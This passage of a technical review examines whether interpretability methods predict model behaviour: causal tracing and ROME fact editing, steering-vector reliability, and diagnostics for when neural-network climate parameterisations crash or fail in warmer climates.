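The effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. A large effect means this activation alone can restore much of the missing information.

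Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLP modules, the parts of a transformer layer that process each token separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later carries this information to the position where the model predicts the answer.

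They tested this with an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats a weight matrix W inside one MLP as a memory. A vector k, the key, identifies the subject, and Wk is the value the memory returns. To insert a new fact, ROME finds the key k* for the subject and a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix to

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*].

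The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*, so the edit stores the new fact, and C helps keep the values for other keys almost unchanged. For example, if C is the identity matrix and k* is (1, 0), the edit replaces the first column of W with v* and leaves the second column unchanged.

Meng and colleagues tried to insert thousands of false facts, for example that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They checked whether the new answer had become more probable than the old one, both for the original wording and for paraphrases. They also checked whether the old answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

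| Method on GPT-2 XL | New fact, original wording | New fact, paraphrased | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a network that learns to make edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures, and it worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest average effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how. But they found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needed separate edits, so ROME changes something narrower than what people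 usually mean by a fact.

### Location and the best place to edit

The agreement between tracing and editing was an agreement between averages. Hase and colleagues checked whether it held for individual facts. If the explanation is right and tracing places one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, editing layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and scored each edit by

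(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability as far as it could go.

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, edits were slightly less successful where tracing found a stronger effect (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

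Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held for other measures of success, including paraphrases, and for other editing methods. Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Even when they trained the model to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses, the tracing results explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

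Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that only some of them happen to. A transformer builds up information over successive layers, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. On this view, causal tracing may still correctly identify where information about a fact appears in the unedited model. But ROME's success isn't good evidence that it does, because edits also succeed in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

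This weakens a common argument in interpretability, in which researchers identify a component, change it, and treat the expected change in behaviour as confirmation. If they could have produced the same change at most other places in the network, the result is little evidence about the component they chose.

### Implied facts and other formats

If an edit really changes a fact stored in a model, the model's answers to related questions should change too. For example, an edit that moves Lionel Messi to a team in another country should also change the model's answer about which country he lives in. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark to test this. It includes questions that combine the new fact with another one, such as the profession of a person's new sibling, and questions about facts that should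 stay the same, such as who that person's mother is. They counted only edits that succeeded on the edited fact itself, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

Average accuracy for ROME and two other methods that change weights was between 38 and 66 per cent, depending on the model and the type of fact. The edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same subject. But on GPT-2 XL, ROME correctly answered only 38 per cent of the questions that combined facts and 27 per cent of those whose answers followed by a logical rule. Other facts about the edited subject that should have stayed the same did so only 38 per cent of the time. So ROME can leave facts about similar subjects unchanged while damaging unrelated knowledge about the subject it edits.

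Cohen and colleagues got better results from the simplest alternative, which was to leave the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". On average, this beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion weights) and by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion). These models could therefore work out many of the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt, but editing the weights didn't make the fact available in the same way.

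This shows that an explanation of how the model completes one sentence is a poor basis for predicting how an edit will affect its completions of others. It doesn't prove that Meng and colleagues located the fact wrongly. A model may store Messi's team and his country of residence separately, and editing one would then leave the other in place even if the edit changed exactly the right weights.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the problem lies in how researchers locate facts. Causal tracing finds components that affect the final answer, which may include components that only put a fact into the format the prompt requires. Editing those leaves the original fact in the model, where a differently worded question may retrieve it. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers that first add the fact to the representation of the subject. They predicted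 that edits to these layers would carry over to new formats, because every format would draw on the same information.

Their main test used facts about athletes who play football, baseball or basketball. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the researchers trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to assign 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport. They compared this with editing the same number of weights in places chosen by causal tracing or at random, and with editing the whole model.

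The researchers made all the edits using sentences of the form "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of". When they switched to multiple-choice questions, only the edits to the fact-lookup layers carried over meaningfully, with accuracy more than 40 per cent above the other methods'. They then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63 per cent of the original answers, compared with about 20 per cent for models edited in the lookup layers. Using probes, the researchers could also still read the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited with causal tracing.

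This is stronger support for an explanation than ROME's results, because the researchers had a reason to expect success in a new format and edits elsewhere mostly failed there. It is also compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings, since many locations work for changing the answer to one prompt, but the choice matters more when the change has to hold for a different kind of question. The advantage was smaller in a task that reassigned every player of one sport to golf, where most ways of choosing the weights did about equally well. Guo and colleagues didn't test implied facts of the kind in Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, so it isn't clear whether choosing better locations would help edits update those too.

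### Steering vectors on new prompts

A steering vector changes a model's activations while it runs, but not its weights. To make one, researchers collect questions with two possible answers, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations for the two answers. Adding a multiple λ of it to the activations should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait.

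Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 datasets with two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer, at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of the line fitted to these points. A slope of 2 means raising λ by 1 raises the difference by 2, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

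Even on familiar prompts, the effects varied widely from question to question. In several datasets, the vector pushed almost half the answers in the wrong direction. Part of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", although the researchers had balanced these labels when they made the vectors. A vector that works on average may therefore represent something other than the trait it is named after, which the average alone wouldn't reveal.

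To test steering out of distribution, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, in the system prompt or the user's message. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Steering was somewhat weaker on average with the new prompts, especially for Qwen. How well a vector works on the original prompt is therefore a good indication of whether it will still work when the prompt changes.

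How well steering works on a dataset in one model also helps predict how well it works in another. Across datasets, steerability in Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.769 on the original prompts and 0.586 on the new ones, although the models differ in size and training. The success of steering therefore depends largely on the trait and the questions used to measure it, so it is limited evidence about the internals of either model.

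Steering vectors depend on the idea that a model represents a concept as one direction that means the same thing in every context. Success on familiar prompts is weak evidence for this, because any smooth function is almost linear over a small enough region. Tan and colleagues point out that testing whether the direction keeps its meaning requires steering in different settings, and their results support the idea for some traits but not others.

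*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is more reliable when the activation differences between paired answers point in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer form clearly separate groups. Researchers can check both before steering, using the activations from which they build the vector. But these checks don't solve a problem that Tan and colleagues noticed. Vectors carry over best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaves similarly, so they are less likely to work in a new setting where the model behaves differently. People usually want to steer a model because they expect such a difference.

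## Predicting when a climate simulation will crash

A neural network's failure inside a climate simulation can be unambiguous: the simulated temperatures and humidities grow without limit until the simulation stops. Networks often cause such crashes despite scoring well on stored data, so researchers have examined the networks for earlier warning signs.

### Why an accurate network can crash a simulation

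A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. The boxes are usually 25 to 200 km wide, far too large to show individual thunderclouds. Simulations with boxes under 5 km can represent storms directly, but they need too much computing power to simulate a century. Climate models therefore need a formula, called a parameterisation, that estimates how processes smaller than a box change the box's average temperature and humidity. Experts traditionally write these formulas by hand, but a neural network can learn one from a short high-resolution simulation.

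If x_i lists the temperature and humidity at every height above one patch of ground, the model updates it with

dx_i/dt = g_i(x) + f(x_i),

where g_i covers the processes that the coarse grid can represent, such as winds that bring moisture from neighbouring patches, and f is the network's estimate of the remaining heating and moistening.

Researchers usually train f offline, on stored data in which every input is correct. In a coupled simulation, each output alters the next input. If f predicts slightly too much heating, the air becomes too warm and rises faster, which changes how much moisture arrives. If the network's response enlarges the error, the state drifts out of the training range. A ReLU network's output is unbounded there, so it can predict ever more heating until the simulation crashes. Similar feedback moved the software-repairing agents away from their demonstrations. *climt-paraformer*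 (2026) attributes a typical crash to small biases that accumulate unnoticed until the simulation crosses a stability threshold.

### Reversed cause and effect

Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, trained a network on 80 days of a simulation of an ocean-covered planet with 4 km grid boxes. The network predicted heating and moistening in boxes 160 km wide from the humidity and temperature at 34 heights, the sea temperature and the incoming sunlight. An earlier network had run stably in a single column of air with prescribed winds, but the new one crashed the full simulation within days.

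To find out why, they calculated the network's linear response function. This is its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives

J_ab = ∂f_a/∂x_b,

which gives the change in output a for a small change in input b when the other inputs stay fixed. They evaluated it at the average state of the air above the equator.

Storm clouds start low and grow upwards, so heating at a given height should depend mainly on the air below. Zhiming Kuang had found roughly this pattern by perturbing a detailed cloud simulation. But in the network, heating and moistening at all heights depended strongly on humidity near the tropopause, the top of the layer where most weather occurs. Adding one gram of water per kilogram of air there dried every lower level by more than 10 grams per kilogram per day.

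This reverses cause and effect, because storms carry moisture up to the tropopause. The extra moisture disappears in about three hours, which was also the interval between training snapshots, so high humidity and heavy rain nearly always appeared together. The network could use that correlation without penalty on stored data. In a coupled simulation it can create a loop:

1. Extra humidity near the tropopause makes the network predict more rain and heating.
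2. The heating strengthens the upward motion of the air.
3. The rising air carries more moisture to the tropopause, which strengthens the first step.

Brenowitz and Bretherton trained another network whose inputs left out humidity above the level where pressure is about 450 millibars and temperature above the level where it is about 225 millibars. The simulation then ran for up to 100 days without crashing. Adding layers or weights to the original network had not prevented the crash, which is some evidence that the choice of inputs mattered. But the new simulation still drifted from a realistic climate. After about ten days, its average net rainfall in the tropics was 40 per cent too low.

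The analysis came after the crash, so it explained the failure rather than predicting it. A successful edit followed. The explanation relied on both the trained network's Jacobian and knowledge of how storms work, which was needed to recognise that the Jacobian was wrong.

### Growing waves

The Jacobian describes the network by itself, while a crash depends on how the network and the winds interact. Two quantities can each die away alone and still grow together. Suppose

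da/dt = −a + 2b and db/dt = 2a − b.

If either a or b stays at zero, the other decays. But if both start at 1, both grow exponentially.

In *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020) therefore combined the Jacobian with simplified equations for gravity waves, in which displaced air rises and sinks about its resting height. These waves are the fastest motions in large-scale atmospheric models, and the researchers suspected that they first push the simulation towards the edge of its training range. The equations track small departures of humidity q, static energy s (a measure of temperature adjusted for height) and vertical velocity w from a background state. The entries below form a matrix T, which multiplies (q, s, w) to give their rates of change.

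| Rate of change | Multiplies q | Multiplies s | Multiplies w |
|---|---|---|---|
| dq/dt | M_qq | M_qs | −q̄_z |
| ds/dt | M_sq | M_ss | −s̄_z |
| dw/dt | 0 | −gk²A⁻¹(1/s̄) | −d |

The four M blocks come from the network's Jacobian. The terms q̄_z and s̄_z are the rates at which background humidity and static energy change with height. In the last row, g is gravity, k is 2π divided by the wavelength, A is an operator that links vertical motion at different heights, and d is a damping rate of one fifth per day. (The paper's printed matrix omits the minus signs on q̄_z and s̄_z, but its equations require them.)

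Each eigenvalue λ of T corresponds to a wave whose size changes as e^(λt). The real part of λ is the growth rate, and the wave grows when this is positive. The wave's crests travel at the phase speed, −Im(λ)/k. One wave in the crashing network had a wavelength of 6,283 km, a phase speed of 44 metres per second and a growth rate of 1.29 per day, which would make it about 3.6 times as large every day.

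Brenowitz and colleagues propose that growing waves with phase speeds above 5 metres per second signal a crash, while growing waves that stay in place don't cause one. They applied this criterion to four versions of the 2019 network's Jacobian. The speeds below are the highest among waves that grow by more than 0.05 per day.

| Upper-level humidity | Upper-level temperature | Highest phase speed | Coupled simulation |
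|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Included | 50 m/s | Crashed after 6 days |
| Included | Removed | 50 m/s | Not run |
| Removed | Included | 100 m/s | Not run |
| Removed | Removed | 1 m/s | Stable |

The criterion fits both outcomes, but they were already known from the 2019 paper, and any threshold between 1 and 50 metres per second would also fit them. The two versions in the middle rows could have provided a proper test, but nobody ran them for the paper. The criterion implies that both would crash, whereas the account of the tropopause might suggest that removing humidity alone would be enough to prevent a crash.

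The bottom row also combines results from two different networks. For the wave calculation, the researchers set entries of the original network's Jacobian to zero, but the network that ran stably was trained from the start without the corresponding inputs.

### A second climate model

The edit did not work on networks trained with another climate model, SPCAM, which places a small cloud simulation inside each large grid box. Brenowitz and colleagues studied two such networks with the same nine-layer architecture. One learned from cloud simulations with 8 columns and ran for several years when coupled. The other learned from simulations with 32 columns, was tuned less, and crashed every simulation within 2 to 15 days. It still crashed after about three days when humidity and temperature in the upper half of the atmosphere were removed. Its instabilities also developed more gradually and outside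 the tropics, so the cause was probably different.

The wave calculation also needed changes. The raw Jacobian gave growing waves faster than 300 metres per second even for the network that ran for years, so the criterion would have wrongly forecast a crash. Because the researchers knew this network was stable, they suspected that the raw Jacobian exaggerated the network's response to larger disturbances. They therefore multiplied each input by 1 + z, where z is zero-mean random noise, and averaged the Jacobians over many noisy copies.

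With 1 per cent noise, the stable network had only a few slowly growing waves. The unstable one had many that grew at a rate of about 1 per day and travelled at 5 to 20 metres per second. This difference correctly separates the two networks, but the researchers had chosen the background state by tracing a crash back to where it began, which someone predicting a crash in advance could not do.

The calculation also implied that more noise should stabilise the unstable network. As noise rose from 1 to 25 per cent, the growth rate of the network's fastest-growing travelling wave fell from about 1 to about 0.001 per day, with a sharp drop near 16 per cent. Brenowitz and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's prediction in each grid column with the average of 128 predictions from noisy inputs. They ran simulations at five noise levels, each from four starting dates. With 15 per cent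 noise or less, no simulation lasted more than 21 days. At 20 per cent, simulations could run longer, and the largest improvement came between 15 and 20 per cent.

This is the paper's best evidence that the wave calculation can forecast something new. The calculation predicted the effect of an edit, and roughly how much noise was required, before the coupled runs that tested it. The agreement is also surprising, since the equations ignore the Earth's rotation and these crashes began outside the tropics. But the test involved only one network, and the background state came from that network's earlier crash. The paper's other successes mostly explain crashes that had already happened.

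Brenowitz and colleagues don't recommend noise as a general remedy, because it pushes inputs outside the training range, where large errors are likely. In *A Fortran-Keras Deep Learning Bridge for Scientific Computing* (2020), Ott, Pritchard and colleagues add that noise increases the computation the simulation needs, and argue that better tuning avoids both problems.

### Warnings from inputs and architecture

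Later researchers tested other warning signs before coupling their networks to a climate model. In *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON*, Heuer, Schwabe and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two months of high-resolution simulations of the tropical Atlantic. They calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs according to how far each moves it from the average. Rain in the air accounted for more than half of the total, and snow came second. This again reversed cause and effect, since in a coupled simulation the network must predict the storm before there is any rain.

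They trained a second network without rain and snow, which lowered its offline R², the share of variation explained, by only about 0.03. They expected this network to do better outside the training region. They then coupled both networks to the climate model ICON and ran each from ten starting dates. When applied to the whole globe, the full network crashed in 6 to 18 hours in every run. The network without rain and snow lasted about 115 days on average, and two of its ten runs completed all 180 days. When applied only in the tropics, both networks completed every run.

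So the reversed relation did not cause a crash by itself and seems to have become dangerous in climates unlike the training data. But the full network also produced far too little heavy rain in the tropics, as one would expect from the explanation. The most intense 0.01 per cent of its rainfall began at 1.34 mm per hour, compared with 13.07 for the trimmed network and 18.44 in the high-resolution simulation.

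The forecast came before the coupled runs and used the trained network's sensitivities. But the test compared only one full network with one trimmed network, so the results from ten starting dates don't show how much retraining would have changed the outcome.

Heuer and colleagues also found scattered, physically implausible patterns in models built from decision trees, including a random forest, and suggest that such models are probably unsuitable for coupling. They didn't test this by coupling any, and earlier evidence suggests that random forests may be suitable. In *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics* (Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues, 2020), a neural network was more accurate offline than a random forest trained on the same data, but the simulation using the network crashed after about 7 days, while the one using the forest completed its full 10 days. A random forest can't predict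 values beyond its training range, which may protect a simulation even if the forest relies on the wrong inputs.

A network's architecture can also indicate that a simulation may crash. *On the importance of learning non-local dynamics for stable data-driven climate modeling* (Pahlavan, Hassanzadeh and Alexander, 2024) studies a one-dimensional model of winds high above the equator, which reverse direction about every 14 months. Waves travelling upwards drive the reversals, so the force on the air at one height depends on the winds at all the heights below.

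The networks were convolutional, so each output depends on a limited window of inputs, called the receptive field. In a wind model with 35 levels, a network with a receptive field of 19 levels produced unrealistic reversals, while one with a receptive field of 55 ran accurately for 1,000 simulated years. Both had about 15,000 weights and an offline R² near 0.99. The researchers then trained 180 networks for wind models with 11 to 179 levels. A network was stable only if its receptive field was larger than the number of levels. Offline error did not separate stable networks from unstable ones, and some networks with almost identical errors behaved differently.

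This is a larger test than the four-row table, and the rule beat an obvious method that takes less work. "Unstable" here means that the timing of the reversals was too irregular or too regular, not necessarily that the simulation crashed. The receptive field follows from the architecture, so the forecast doesn't require inspecting the trained weights. The forecast combines a fact about the design with knowledge of how waves affect wind. Pahlavan and colleagues calculated an "effective" receptive field from the Jacobian, which depends on the weights, but used it to explain selected networks and not to sort all 180.

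### Offline error across thousands of networks

The simplest warning sign is the network's error on stored data, or offline error. Ott and colleagues trained 108 networks on the difficult 32-column version of the SPCAM data and coupled each one to the climate model. Simulations tended to crash earlier when the network had a higher offline error (rank correlation −0.73). The five best networks completed five-year simulations, whereas the previously published design had crashed in under three days. Careful tuning therefore solved the crashing problem, which removing the upper-level inputs had not done.

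The training settings carried much of the same information. The choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) had a rank correlation of −0.70 with how long the simulation lasted. No network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent lasted more than 1,000 steps, or about three weeks. As with the bracket networks, someone who knew only the training settings could have predicted quite well how long these simulations would last.

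Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale and without that optimiser in *Navigating the Noise*. They trained 330 networks in each of nine configurations, 2,970 in total, and tried to run each for a simulated year. The table shows five of the configurations. Offline error is the average error in heating, and coupled error is the median temperature error among simulations that completed the year.

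| Configuration | Offline error (K/day) | Completed the year | Coupled error (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 42.7% | 3.48 |
| Training on absolute instead of squared error | 1.91 | 75.1% | 4.64 |
| No dropout (random disabling of units in training) | 1.85 | 28.5% | 2.51 |
| Training on three climates | 1.93 | 70.0% | 3.24 |
| No information from the previous time step | 2.50 | 10.0% | 4.28 |

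Removing dropout lowered offline error but made crashes more common. Training on absolute error also lowered offline error and made crashes much rarer, but the surviving simulations were less accurate. Training on three climates hardly changed offline error, yet it made crashes rarer in coupled simulations and the surviving ones more accurate. Ranking these designs by offline error would have missed most of these effects on crashes and accuracy.

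Offline error was more useful within a single design. Among the standard networks that completed the year, its rank correlation with coupled temperature error was 0.855. Lin and colleagues also measured offline error on data from several climates, since crashes might reflect poor performance out of distribution. That measure usually predicted coupled error less well than the ordinary test did.

The study also shows that comparing only a few networks can easily mislead. The network with the smallest temperature biases of all 2,970 came from a configuration less stable than the standard one. Lin and colleagues estimate that detecting the smallest difference they found would take 384 networks per configuration, although 29 would be enough to detect the effect of dropout. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) likewise found that some networks differing only in random seed varied in stability and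 drift when coupled. The wave criterion has been tried on only three networks and edited versions of them. Lin and colleagues' ensemble would allow a far stronger test, but they compared measures of offline error, not Jacobians or waves.

Any such diagnostic should also be compared with a short coupled run. More than half of the ensemble's standard networks crashed before completing the simulated year. Across the ensemble, crashes were most common in the first month, so a one-month trial would catch many of them even if no one understood the cause. It would miss slower failures, such as those of Heuer and colleagues' trimmed network, and it requires the engineering work of connecting the network to the climate model. A wave calculation avoids that work and can suggest what to change. Developers still rely on coupled trials. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*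 (2026), for example, ran its network in ICON for a simulated year to look for inconsistencies before attempting ten-year runs.

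## Climate emulators in a warmer world

People use climate models largely to describe conditions that nobody has yet observed, so a network that runs stably in today's climate also has to work in a warmer one. Early tests went badly. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) recounts that in 2018 Paul O'Gorman and John Dwyer trained a random forest to represent moist convection, in which warm, damp air rises and forms storms, and that it did poorly in the tropics of a climate 6.5 K (6.5 °C) warmer than its training climate. Also in 2018, Stephan Rasp, Michael Pritchard and Pierre Gentine found that a neural network coped with climates 1 to 2 K warmer but made large errors at 4 K. Later work forced such a network to obey conservation laws almost exactly, but the errors remained.

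A forest can't produce values above those in its training data. A neural network has no such ceiling, so its failure needs another explanation.

### Why warmer air leaves the training range

The amount of water vapour air can hold rises almost exponentially with temperature. Near sea level, saturated air contains about 22 grams per kilogram at 27 °C and about 36 grams at 35 °C. Air at 80 per cent of saturation contains about 18 grams at the lower temperature and 29 grams at the higher one. A network trained only on the cooler climate has never received an input as high as 29 grams, even though the air is equally close to saturation in both cases.

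Two exceptions, a network that represented ocean currents and another that classified thunderstorms, generalised well to a warmer climate. Both relied heavily on velocities, whose distributions hardly change with warming, which fits this account. But the thunderstorm researchers also credited their training methods, so the choice of inputs may not be the only reason.

From this reasoning, we can expect errors from any network that takes the amount of vapour as an input, but we can't predict their size or direction. Beucler and colleagues report that different ways of training a network on the same data can lead to drastically different predictions in a warmer climate. The size and direction of the errors therefore depend on the trained network, and inspecting it might help predict them.

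### Inputs that change less with warming

The laws of physics are the same in a warmer climate, so applying an emulator there is a case of covariate shift. Beucler and colleagues reasoned that a network would hardly need to extrapolate if its inputs had similar distributions in every climate, so they replaced three of the inputs with ones whose distributions vary less between climates.

| Raw input | Replacement | Why it changes less with warming |
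|---|---|---|
| Specific humidity (vapour per kilogram of air) at each height | Relative humidity, which is specific humidity divided by its saturation value | It nearly always lies between 0 and 1 |
| Temperature at each height | The buoyancy there of a plume of air rising from near the surface | It compares the air at that height with surface air, and both warm |
| Latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries up from the surface | The flux rescaled by how far the air near the surface is from saturation | It depends mainly on wind speed and air density |

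Subtracting a fixed number of degrees from every temperature would not have worked, because temperatures at the tropopause stay roughly the same while the surface warms.

To check whether a replacement had the intended effect, the researchers compared its distributions p and q in two climates using the Hellinger distance,

H(p, q) = √( ½ ∫ [√p(x) − √q(x)]² dx ),

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The check treats each variable separately, so it can miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar values.

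They then trained networks to predict heating and moistening from storms and other small-scale processes in three atmospheric models. The first was SPCAM, set up as an ocean-covered planet, and the second was a related model with continents and seasons. The third, SAM, simulates storms across most of the globe without placing a separate small simulation inside each grid box. For the first two, the networks were trained on a climate 4 K colder than a reference climate like today's and tested on one 4 K warmer than the reference, a difference of 8 K. For SAM, only a 4 K difference between training and test climates was available.

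On the ocean-covered planet, all the networks were about equally accurate in the cold climate. In the warm tropics, the raw network's mean squared error rose about tenfold. Switching to relative humidity cut that error by a factor of 5 to 10. Plume buoyancy reduced it further for all four outputs, and the rescaled heat flux did the same for all but heating by sunlight. With all three changes, the error was within about 25 per cent of that of a raw network trained in the warm climate.

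A warmer climate may be harder to predict, even for a network trained on it. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) criticises warming tests that treat every climate as equally predictable. Comparing the transferred network with the warm-trained one gives a fairer measure of how much accuracy is lost in the transfer, because both networks face the same difficulty.

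With longer training, the neural network that used raw inputs improved in the cold training climate but got worse in the warm one. Someone who tracked only its error in the cold climate would have become more confident in it. A linear regression on the same inputs also generalised better than the network, although it fitted the training climate less well.

Even with the new inputs, networks trained on the ocean-covered planet made substantial errors on the one with continents. Standard methods for reducing overfitting made these errors smaller. The rescaled heat flux is also less effective over land, where evaporation from soil and plants doesn't follow the same rule as evaporation from the ocean. All the tests were offline, so they don't show whether a climate model coupled to one of these networks would run stably.

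The work includes a real forecast. The researchers ranked possible replacement inputs by how well networks generalised from −4 K to 0 K in SPCAM, and the ranking held when they then tested at +4 K and in the other atmospheric models. They had looked at how the inputs were distributed in the warm climate, but they didn't use its outputs to choose among the replacements. Physical reasoning alone wasn't enough to choose them. In early experiments, replacing only temperature seemed to make generalisation worse, and it helped only once relative humidity had replaced specific humidity.

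This forecast rests on knowledge of the atmosphere, not of any trained network's weights.

### Attribution after the result

Once they knew which networks generalised, Beucler and colleagues used SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, to investigate why. They combined the values into a matrix with entries

M_ij = average of [sign(x_i − x̄_i) × SHAP(x_i, y_j)],

where x̄_i is the average of input x_i and SHAP(x_i, y_j) is that input's Shapley value for output y_j. Suppose above-average humidity at some height adds 3 units to the predicted heating, and below-average humidity there subtracts 3. Both cases contribute +3, so the entry is positive when an input and an output tend to rise together.

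In the raw network, heating at any height depended on temperature and humidity at almost every other height. Some of this is plausible, because air rises from the surface through the whole column. But humidity high in the atmosphere also influenced moistening lower down, which suggests the same reversal of cause and effect that Brenowitz and Bretherton found in their crashing network. In the network with transformed inputs, each output depended mostly on inputs near the same height. Its matrix also changed much less between versions trained in cold and warm climates.

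The researchers conclude that more local relations help a network generalise. But part of that locality comes from the inputs. Plume buoyancy at 5 km already contains information about air near the surface, so a network can use a distant influence while appearing to rely only on conditions at 5 km. The main maps also come from networks trained in the warm climate, not from those that had to generalise from the cold climate to the warm one.

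This explanation therefore came after the results. Researchers could test whether locality predicts errors in advance by measuring it in many networks trained in the cold climate, then comparing it with their errors in the warm one. The networks would all need to receive the same inputs, because otherwise the choice of inputs might predict the errors just as well.

### Learning the inputs from data

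Choosing inputs by hand takes expertise and trial and error. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, describe a way to learn them. An encoder turns temperature and water content at 30 heights into three new numbers per height. A decoder has to rebuild the original inputs from all three, while a second network predicts the effects of storms from only two of them. The third can hold information that differs between climates. Training minimises

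L = (1 − λ_pred − λ_EMD) · L_rec + λ_pred · L_pred + λ_EMD · EMD(Z₀, Z₊₄),

where L_rec is the decoder's error, L_pred is the prediction error in the control climate, and the λs set the balance between the terms. The last term is the earth mover's distance between the two shared numbers in the control climate, Z₀, and in a climate 4 K warmer, Z₊₄. For a single variable, it is the average gap between sorted values. If one climate gives 1, 2 and 5 and the other gives 2, 4 and 6, the gaps are 1, 2 and 1, and the distance is about 1.33.

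An encoder could make this distance zero by giving every input the same code, but that code would be useless for prediction. The researchers therefore chose the largest λ_EMD that still left enough variation in the codes.

The table compares CERA with two other networks, one that used raw inputs and one that used relative humidity and plume buoyancy. R² is averaged over the outputs.

| Inputs | Control climate | 4 K warmer |
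|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and plume buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

In a separate test on the outputs that Beucler and colleagues used, CERA and the handmade inputs did about equally well in the warm climate, but the handmade inputs gave more consistent results across random seeds. The raw network predicted far too many rainfall extremes in the warm climate, and the network with handmade inputs predicted too few. CERA matched the most intense rain, above 300 mm per day, but produced too little between 40 and 300 mm per day.

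CERA needs inputs from the warmer climate during training, though not the correct outputs, so those inputs are not entirely new to it in testing. Matching the distributions of codes across the two climates doesn't guarantee that the same code should produce the same output in both, and Liu and O'Gorman accept that some processes may have no climate-invariant form. No network was trained in the warm climate for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 0.75 to 0.53 occurs because the warmer climate is harder to predict.

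The learned codes might reveal something about how the network works, but the paper doesn't interpret them. For future work, it suggests searching for short formulas that describe them. Its evidence for generalisation comes entirely from offline tests of the network on warm data.

In *A decadal hybrid GCM simulation using deep-learning-based cloud and convection parameterization*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network only on the present climate and coupled it to a climate model with realistic geography. With sea-surface temperatures raised by 4 K, the simulation ran stably for ten years. It closely matched SPCAM in the warm climate and was no less accurate there than in the present one.

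For this version, the researchers had added incoming sunlight, infrared radiation from the surface and the fraction of land as inputs. They describe the run as the first of its kind to succeed without training data from a warmer climate. The earlier failure at 4 K therefore wasn't a limit on neural networks in general. The researchers showed that the network worked by running the simulation, and they don't claim to have predicted this from its weights. An explanation of why this network succeeded when Rasp's failed would be valuable, especially if it could also be used to predict which new networks would succeed.

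### Warmer seas in whole-atmosphere emulators

Other emulators replace the entire atmospheric model. They usually take sea-surface temperatures as an external input and predict the atmosphere's next state, so researchers can test them by raising those temperatures everywhere by 2 or 4 K.

CAMulator imitates a conventional atmospheric model called CAM6, which can run the same warm experiments to provide reference results. Chapman, Schreck and colleagues (*CAMulator*, 2025) trained it on simulated weather from 1979 to 2010. It has about 751 million weights and makes corrections at every step to conserve dry air, water and energy. The final version never crashed, even at +4 K. However, its northern winters were too cold in both warm experiments, with the largest temperature errors in polar regions and over sea ice. Winds over the North Atlantic also did not strengthen as they did in CAM6.

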